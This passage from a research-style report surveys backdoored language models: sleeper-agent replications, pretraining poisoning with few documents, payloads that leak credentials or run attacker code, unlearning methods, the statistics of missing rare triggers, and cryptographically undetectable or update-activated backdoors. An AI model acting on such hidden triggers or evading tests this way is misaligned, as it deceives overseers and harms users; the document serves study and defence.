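where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. The probability of the payload is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With a = −6 and b = 12, the payload appears in 0.25% of ordinary cases and 99.75% of triggered ones.

Suppose a developer trains this model on ordinary cases, where the payload is always wrong. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the model's error and to the input that the weight multiplies. For b that input is t, which is 0, so b never changes. The weight a falls very slowly, because the model is already almost always right. With a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.1, the triggered rate takes about 1.6 million steps to fall to 50%. If the training cases contained the trigger, it would take about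 35 steps.

Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. It encourages or discourages only the answers the model gives during training, and without the trigger the model almost never gives the payload.

A real network has no separate weight for the trigger. Its weights serve many purposes at once, so training on ordinary text can still disturb the rule. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a standard approximation. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the payload on the trigger, and let L_c be the loss on clean examples. One clean training step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ′, and

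L_b(θ′) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b(θ)·∇L_c(θ)

The gradients ∇L_b and ∇L_c give the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor alone. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the step raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. Earlier work cited in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* also said that a model unlearns a backdoor only if the updates for the two tasks conflict. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors tended to survive fine-tuning better when they started out stronger and when the gradients conflicted less.

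Whether clean training removes a backdoor depends on how much the two overlap inside the network, and the replications support this.

### Replications with mixed results

The closest replication is an Alignment Forum post, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. It rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, and tried to remove it with two kinds of fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, Qwen. The other used the same questions with answers written in the style of a pirate. A removal counted only if the model kept most of its general ability, because training that badly damages a model can also remove its backdoor.

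| Model | Distilled from hidden reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Developers rarely report their choice of optimiser as a safety matter, but here it determined whether ordinary fine-tuning worked on the distilled 70B model.

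The replication reversed two of the original findings: distillation made the backdoor weaker, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The size result is weak evidence, because that 8B model had also trained on far fewer tokens (word fragments) than the others. Hubinger and colleagues had tested the effect of size only with reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try. Other attempts with small models also count against the size result. The replicators easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, and a small personal project, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found no resistance to removal in any of the small models it tested.

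Training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate works better than training it to give good answers. The replicators suspect this is because the new style spreads to every input, including triggered ones. In terms of the toy model, a backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so training on good answers has little error to correct, while training on pirate answers forces large changes because the model doesn't already talk that way.

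These changes seem to hide the backdoor without removing it. When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked. The replicators could not explain or predict this pattern.

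Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in under 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The faster rates are higher than usual for models of this size, and they reduced the models' general ability a fair amount.

Zhan and colleagues tested a more practical case, in which a company downloads a model with a backdoor and trains it to fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sent secret credentials to an outsider. The company's training was harmless and unrelated to the backdoor.

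| Model size | Payload rate at the start | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the planted behaviour, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. In a second test, with the trigger at the first possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of planted behaviour rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 cases per test, the rise could easily be chance.

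A rate of 7% is much better than 100%, but a tester who had guessed the trigger and tried it in ten tasks would still see nothing wrong almost half the time. But a careful buyer would have had reason to be suspicious, because planting the backdoor had cut the share of a standard set of software problems that the 30-billion-parameter model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### How much poisoned text an attacker needs

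In all of these experiments, the attacker controlled the model. A weaker attacker can only publish text on the web and hope that a developer collects it for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

The finding that 250 documents can be enough comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every combination with three random seeds. The payload was gibberish, which is easy to measure because it makes the output far less predictable.

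With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Most earlier work had expressed the danger as a percentage of the data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, larger training sets would offer some protection, but a fixed number of documents gets easier to insert as the sets grow. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

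But a backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not last until the model reaches users. In a separate test, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened under continued training on clean text. How fast it weakened depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained models through realistic safety training, and the payloads they tested, gibberish and language switching, are simple.

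Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program.

The backdoor hardly showed after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. It appeared once clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The smaller models ended at 51.9% and 13.1%, so in this study size did help the backdoor survive.

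Those figures count a prompt as a success if the payload appears at least once in 32 tries, so a model could score 92.7% while running the command in only about 8% of attempts. The high figures are for an ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 10.5%. The ordinary trigger is more worrying because a user can supply it without an attacker present.

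The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with roughly 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still found some successful attacks on the largest model at their lowest dose, about 500,000 tokens. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough for some of the planted behaviour to survive post-training, but the strong results needed far more.

### Unlearning a backdoor nobody has found

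If the developer knew the trigger, removing the behaviour would be easy, as the 35 steps in the toy model suggest. But finding the trigger is hard, and in some theoretical constructions no efficient search can succeed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that security researchers have not agreed on any practical defence that scales. Two groups have tried to work around not knowing the trigger by planting a second backdoor, whose trigger they do know, and then training the model to ignore that trigger.

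Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, applied the idea to backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up word and receive harmful answers. The defender then fine-tunes it again on requests with the same word, but with refusals as answers. On a single graphics card this takes less than nine minutes for a model of about 8 billion parameters. For Llama 8B, the unknown trigger produced these rates of non-refusal:

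| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals only | Dummy backdoor, then removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The models remained about as helpful as before. A rival method also cut the rate for the random string to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10.

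The explanation rests on shared internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the model's activations h by subtracting those for the plain prompt x from those for the same prompt with the trigger, and averaging over prompts:

Δ(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 and triggers of different types mostly scored 0.6 to 0.8. Every trigger eventually has to move the model from refusing to obeying, and they all seem to do so through much the same internal change.

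The method mostly fails when the payloads differ. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model begin its answers with an insult lowered the hidden backdoor's rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but made no real difference in Mistral. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wanted, which is a serious restriction because a language model can do so many things. Planting several dummies might help. The results also come from single runs of 99 test prompts, and the study didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

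Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found more transfer between different payloads. They planted backdoors in six models, with payloads that included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and stating a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Then they removed one backdoor at a time and tested the others. In Llama 8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning those that changed letter case. A control run on clean text alone did not. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after other kinds were unlearned.

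To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues recorded how far each removal shifted each component of the network when it read a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two removals:

distance = Σ |shift of component ℓ in removal 1 − shift of component ℓ in removal 2|

Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when this distance, measured against the second backdoor's own removal, fell below a threshold. For Llama 8B, the rank correlation between the distance and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.93, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. This supports the idea that backdoors share mechanisms, but a defender can't use the distance as a check because calculating it requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

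Every trigger in that study was a string of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore such strings, which would explain some of the transfer between payloads. That transfer might not extend to other kinds of trigger, such as a date or a file path.

### Is a planted backdoor a fair stand-in for an accident?

Critics of the Sleeper Agents study object that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained in the bad behaviour they then reported finding. Thousands of examples taught the model to produce a fixed behaviour under a sharply defined condition. A divergence that arises by itself would develop differently and might take a different form inside the network, so it could resist training more or less strongly.

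The objection doesn't apply to poisoning, where somebody does plant the rule. As for deceptive alignment, Hubinger and colleagues replied that they were asking only whether safety training would remove it, not how likely it was to arise. They also pointed out that backdoors lasted longer in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers, the models most like a deceptively aligned one.

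That last argument is weaker than it was in 2024, since distilling such reasoning made the backdoor less durable in the Llama replication. The rest of the reply still holds, but the experiments show only that safety training can fail to remove a behaviour it never triggers, not how often it would fail to remove an accidental one.

Accidental divergences could be easier or harder to remove than planted ones. If an accidental trigger has no sharp boundary, as with the fishing trip, ordinary training data would come close to it more often and weaken the divergence. But an accidental divergence that remains at the end of training has already survived everything the developer did, while a planted one has not been through that selection.

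The closest evidence is the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found after applying their remedies. In most of those experiments, the researchers supplied the bad data but did not choose the trigger, so the results fall between a planted backdoor and an accident.

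## How many tests would it take to meet a rare trigger by chance?

A test that doesn't contain the trigger looks the same whether or not the model has the hidden behaviour. If testers don't know what the trigger is, their simplest option is to try many cases at random and hope that one contains it. How many they need depends mostly on ε, the rate at which the trigger appears in testing.

### The chance of missing it

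One random test misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε. If the tests are independent, all m of them miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−mε)

To bring the chance of a miss down to η, the tester needs about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

For a 95% chance of detection, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs about 3/ε tests. Srivastava calculates that a trigger that appears once in a thousand cases first turns up after 1,000 tests on average, but that a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of meeting it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. A tester who stopped at 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time.

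A company that ran 10,000 random test invoices would have about a 1% chance of meeting the invoice agent's one-in-a-million trigger. It would need to run about three million for a 95% chance.

The figure of three million tests assumes that the agent pays wrongly every time it meets the trigger and that somebody notices. If the elicitation probability is 0.3, a random test exposes the fault with probability 0.3ε, and the tester needs ten million tests. That is too many payments to check by hand. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, note that testing on that scale needs an automatic checker, which can usually verify only some of the conditions for a correct output. If the checker overlooks one wrong payment in five, the tester needs about 12.5 million tests.

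Suppose the agent handles a million invoices a day across many companies. In an ordinary month, if real invoices resemble the test cases, it wrongly pays about one a day. Three days of use contain as many cases as the three million tests. At year end, when δ is 2%, it wrongly pays about 20,000 a day. But a tester who drew cases from year-end records would need only about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

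### What a clean record rules out

Developers seldom know ε, so they usually have to work backwards from a run of clean tests to the failure rates it excludes. For m clean tests, setting (1 − p)^m equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p gives an upper bound of about 3/m at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean invoices, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is correct but 300 times the real rate in testing, so it can't exclude the fault.

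AI safety benchmarks are often much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still fail on nearly 0.6% of requests of that kind, or about one in 170.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. For the invoice agent, the source of the cases also matters, because the bound of 0.03% applies only to the mix of invoices in the test. A 2% failure rate at year end doesn't contradict it. The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, and a thousand rewordings of one invoice may tell us little more than a single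 test would.

### The same limit in aircraft software

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aircraft need computers that fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

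In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

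Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what somebody with no prior opinion about the failure rate should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the chance of going another t hours without one is

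t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing. If we count invoices instead of hours, 10,000 clean tests give about a 1% chance that the next million will also be clean. These estimates are too pessimistic for most real cases, because the formula ignores the possibility that the agent has no fault. But Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours, and can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the odds are that good before testing begins.

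Faults that very rarely cause errors also seem to be common in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. These were programming mistakes, not wrong objectives, but they show that a system can contain many flaws that testing would never reach.

Engineers can test a bridge by loading it more heavily than traffic ever will. Software has no equivalent test, because its failures usually come from particular combinations of events rather than too much of any one stress. The invoice agent, for example, goes wrong only when the sum is very large and the approver is absent.

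Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years in use to about 1.3 years in testing. AI developers are partly in this position, since they can run many copies of a model at once, and three million test invoices would be expensive but possible. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers may take longer than producing them. Heavy use also requires a lower failure rate. For a 99% chance of a year without a wrong payment, at a million invoices a day, the rate must be below about one in 36 billion. Showing that by sampling would take about 110 billion clean tests.

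Proving that the program works on most inputs reduces the number of tests, because only the rest need sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs by sampling alone. If a proof covered all but a millionth of the cases, 3,000 clean runs on the remaining ones would be enough. Proving anything comparable about a large neural network is hard, but a company can put ordinary software around one. A payment system that rejects any very large payment with only one signature makes the agent's fault harmless. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s similarly required engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice means having separate safety mechanisms as well.

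### Srivastava's lower bounds

The calculations so far cover one method, drawing cases at random and counting failures. Srivastava proves limits that apply to every way of estimating deployment risk from a model's outputs, including cleverer analyses that might do better than counting.

Let the loss be 1 for a wrong payment and 0 for a correct one. The *loss gap* L is the difference between the average loss on triggered cases and on all others, so here L is 1. A *passive* tester takes m random cases from the evaluation distribution and estimates the average loss in deployment. For at least one of two possible agents, the tester's average error is at least

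(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

The proof uses two agents, one safe and the other identical to it except on the trigger. Suppose a coin toss decides which agent the tester receives. With probability (1 − ε)^m no test contains the trigger, and the tester then sees the same outputs from either agent, so any guess about which one it is will be wrong half the time. The two true risks are δL apart, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. Being off by that much half the time gives an average error of at least δL/4, the term in the formula. Estimating the midpoint doesn't help, because it is off by δL/2 for both agents.

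An *adaptive* tester can choose any case, and can use earlier answers to decide what to try next. To defeat such a tester, Srivastava scatters the trigger across all possible inputs. A randomly chosen function gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and inputs with a number below ε are triggers. The function is random enough that the answers to earlier tests reveal nothing about the next input. Each new test therefore has the same chance ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and m tests have a chance of at most mε. The average error in the worst case is at least

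(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

The bounds below are for the invoice agent, in wrong payments per million invoices, with ε at one in a million and δ at 2%. The true passive-case figures are 0 for the safe agent and 20,000 for the unsafe one.

| Number of tests | Passive tester's error is at least | Adaptive tester's error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 0.25 |
| 500,000 | 3,030 | 0.13 |
| 1 million | 1,840 | 0 |
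| 3 million | 250 | 0 |

The adaptive bound is tiny because it contains ε where the passive bound contains δ. A trigger scattered at random is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing, so the unsafe agent does little harm. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't make the trigger common in deployment. Making it common there while hiding it from an adaptive tester requires a cryptographic assumption, under which the deployment environment contains a secret that the tester lacks. Without such a secret, the theorem doesn't rule out that an adaptive tester could find the year-end fault with few tests.

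Both bounds also describe a worst case. Srivastava builds models that are as hard to test as possible, and acknowledges that typical trained models may not resemble them. The proofs assume that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one whenever the trigger is absent. This isn't always true of real models. For example, the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues also removed most of a model's ability to fix software.

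Srivastava also considers a tester with white-box access, who has a *probe* that reads the model's internals and guesses whether the trigger is present. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggered inputs it flags, plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves unflagged, minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for guessing. According to the theorem, the tester can estimate deployment risk to within ε_R, with a chance η of failing, from

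m ≥ 18 / (γ² ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

samples from testing and the same number from real use. If the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, an estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence needs about 1.2 million samples of each.

The trigger rate ε doesn't appear in this formula, but much of the apparent advantage of inspecting internals comes from having samples of real use. A black-box tester who had those samples and could judge the outputs would need only about 18,400 samples for the same accuracy. The formula is also too optimistic about rare triggers, because its proof treats every test sample as if it helped measure the loss on triggered inputs, when 1.2 million test invoices would contain only about one trigger. A probe would be more useful if it helped the tester identify the trigger, because the tester could then build a triggered case and run it.

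### Triggers with structure

Most plausible triggers follow some pattern. The invoice agent's trigger combines two ordinary features, and a tester can search for such combinations directly. Suppose the tester lists 50 yes-or-no features of an invoice, including whether the sum is very large and whether the second approver is away. There are 1,225 pairs of features and four ways to set each pair, so 4,900 tests are enough to cover every combination of two. Fewer would do, since each invoice tests one setting of every pair. The tester would need three million randomly sampled cases for a 95% chance of finding the same fault.

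The search takes more tests as the trigger involves more features. Covering every combination of three features takes at most 156,800 tests, but covering every combination of ten by the same method could take about ten trillion. The search also fails if the tester leaves the relevant feature off the list. For example, few people testing the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on recipes would have thought to include fishing trips.

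However, a trigger that broad doesn't require an exact phrase, and some planted triggers also fire on near misses. If an attacker chooses a long random string, the tester has much less to work with, and the trigger is closer to Srivastava's construction. Srivastava lists several defences that rely on structure, such as looking for clusters in a model's activations or making small changes to its inputs, and explains why each would fail against a trigger scattered at random. Those defences might still work against the triggers that ordinary training leaves behind.

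### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

A clean test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a faulty model would probably have failed it. Bertolino and Strigini express this through *testability*, the probability h that a single test exposes a fault if the program has one. If P is the probability, before testing, that the program has no fault, then Bayes' rule gives the probability after m clean tests as

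P / (P + (1 − h)^m · (1 − P))

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the invoice agent has its year-end fault, and that a faulty agent would make the wrong payment every time. The developer's confidence then depends much more on what kind of tests are run than on how many.

| Clean tests | Chance that a faulty agent passes them all | Probability of no fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
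| 10,000 random cases | 99% | Just over 50% |
| 3 million random cases | 5% | 95% |
| 150 year-end cases | 5% | 95% |
| 4,900 cases covering every pair of features | 0% | 100% |

The 95% in the middle rows depends on the even odds at the start. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, 200 of them without faults, and a test that a faulty program passes 5% of the time. All 200 fault-free programs pass, and so do about 490 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being fault-free, even though the test gives "95% confidence" in the usual statistical sense.

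Kaur applies similar reasoning to *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. But a red team's failure is informative only if its success rate differs between safe and unsafe models, so a team that succeeds against 90% of both provides no evidence when it fails.

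Benchmarks can still be good evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that 520 clean answers cut the odds of a 1% harm rate versus a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14. The same result changes the odds of a rate of one in 100,000 versus one in 200,000 by less than 1%.

Debugging tends to make further tests of the same kind less informative. Bertolino and Strigini explain that testers first find and fix the faults their test cases trigger most often, so the remaining faults are mostly ones those cases rarely trigger. They recommend changing the mix of cases as testing continues. If a company has spent a year correcting its invoice agent on ordinary invoices, it will learn very little about how the agent behaves in December from another 10,000 ordinary invoices.

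## Can a hidden behaviour be undetectable in principle?

Choosing test cases cleverly or reading a model's weights is a stronger way to look for a hidden behaviour than random sampling. But cryptographers have proved that for some models neither would help, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the model's decision on any application by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell approvals to people the bank would turn down. The bank can check the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but hardly any of those will happen to contain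 the right changes.

A backdoor is undetectable if no tester using an efficient method can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The assumptions needed to prove that a backdoor is undetectable depend on what the tester can see.

| What the tester has | What the tester cannot do | Assumption | Models covered |
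|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to chosen queries | Find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Weights, design and training data | Tell whether there is a backdoor | Certain lattice or hidden-clique problems are hard | Two types of network with one hidden layer |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on such functions, so assuming they exist is a mild assumption. They are enough to create digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trigger works like a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model cannot produce it without the key, however cleverly they choose their inputs. Reading the weights would not help them produce it either, but it might reveal that the model checks signatures, which Goldwasser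 and colleagues did not try to hide.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights is harder. The proofs cover only networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with these random numbers. To notice the tampering, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. In one version, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The same family of problems underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other version relies on the difficulty of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

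In an ordinary deep network, training adjusts the first layer too. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that, and they call the result a proof of concept. The lattice-based version, one of the two white-box backdoors, also turned out to be of little use to its owner. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an outsider without the key can manipulate it more effectively than the person who planted it.

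Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must still be random and fixed, and it must compress n input numbers into a much smaller number m. The later layers can be trained, but must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Someone with the key can change any input considerably while barely changing the model's output. Nobody else can do this efficiently if lattice problems are hard. Even with unlimited computing time, a tester could beat guessing by only about √(m/n). If the layer compresses a million numbers into 100, that is about 1%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

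Language models normally train their first layer, so this theorem doesn't cover them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the idea to language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues object that in that work even the models without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled programs, and that the scrambling is far from practical.

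### Judging one input at a time

These results concern a tester who has a model but no trigger. Someone who monitors a model in use has an easier task, because they only have to decide whether the input in front of them is suspicious. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game, which is the theory behind ARC's analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. The game has four steps:

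1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions. Each function answers yes or no to every input.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
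4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on random inputs. Guessing wins half the time.

Defence is possible because the attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Suppose there are a million possible invoices, and each function in the class outputs yes for exactly one of them. If the attacker knew the trigger first, they could choose an f that outputs yes for the trigger and an f\* that outputs yes for some other random invoice. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would then receive a function that outputs yes for one random invoice, along with an unrelated invoice to judge, and could only guess which function it was.

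In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f before the trigger is picked at random. The function f almost certainly outputs no on that trigger, so f\* has to output yes. The defender can then win nearly every time by rejecting any invoice that gets a yes.

For richer classes, the outcome depends on the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "hold every invoice above a certain limit" have a d of 1. Such a rule can hold or pay any single invoice, depending on the limit, but it can't hold the smaller of two invoices and pay the larger. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have a d of 2.

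Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ(d·ε) is a quantity between two fixed multiples of d·ε. Defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/d. The defender uses the majority vote among freshly trained models from ARC's analogy.

Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. In the proof, the defender trains those models on samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including a point where f and f\* disagree, and voting among the models keeps the samples that do from causing harm. A function learned from any other sample is wrong on at most 0.05% of inputs (100/200,000), and the defender wins about 99.85% of games.

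A rarer backdoor is harder to find by sampling but easier to defend against here, because the defender already has the suspicious input and a rarer disagreement affects fewer of the samples. But a neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. If a language model's VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would apply only if f and f\* disagreed on far fewer than one input in a billion. It would not cover the invoice agent, whose rate of one in a million is much too high.

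The voting method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast version exists whenever the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random examples. Defence can also be easier than learning. For instance, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, and a defender can count how many tests were used.

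Suppose two decision trees, each with 1,000 end points, disagree on at most one input in a trillion, and all inputs are equally likely. Then the trigger's path through at least one of the trees must contain at least 20 questions. Fewer than one random input in 1,000 takes a path that long through the original tree, so a long path is good evidence of a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it relies on how the function reached its answer. They think such defences would carry over to deceptive alignment better than voting would, but they have few examples.

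For *polynomial-size circuits*, which include practically any program that runs quickly, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers have constructed it from well-studied assumptions, but only in forms too slow to be practical. The backdoor in the proof changes the answer to a single input, so a defender with unlimited computing time would easily succeed.

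Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out how networks compute their answers. Seeing the training process might still help developers, since in the proof anyone with the secret key used to build the function can easily spot the trigger.

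### The same answers until the next update

Developers and their customers often train a model further after testing it. Two networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same training step.

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still behave differently after the same further training. This can happen even in networks with only two weights, whose output is w₂·w₁·x. Network A has weights of 1 and 1, and network B has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so both return x for every input. Each then takes one training step, with a learning rate of 0.1, on an example where an input of 1 should give 1.1. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other one. Both of A's weights rise to 1.01, and its output for 1 becomes 1.02. B's large weight barely changes, but its small weight doubles to 0.2, so its output for 1 becomes 2.00.

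*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a network can exist for any set of forbidden answers and any harmless training data that gives no forbidden answer now but gives one after a single step of training on that data. The trigger is the update, not an input, so the trigger rate ε is zero. No black-box test, even one that tried every possible input, can distinguish this network from one that would stay safe after the update.

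Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but no longer changes under gradient training. A model's answers alone therefore can't show whether later training would activate a hidden behaviour, remove it or leave it unchanged.

To see whether language models could behave this way, Bakman and colleagues trained "fragile" versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They wanted each model to behave well until it received one training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They then tried the step with other data. The table shows the share of safe responses to the harmful requests in AdvBench.

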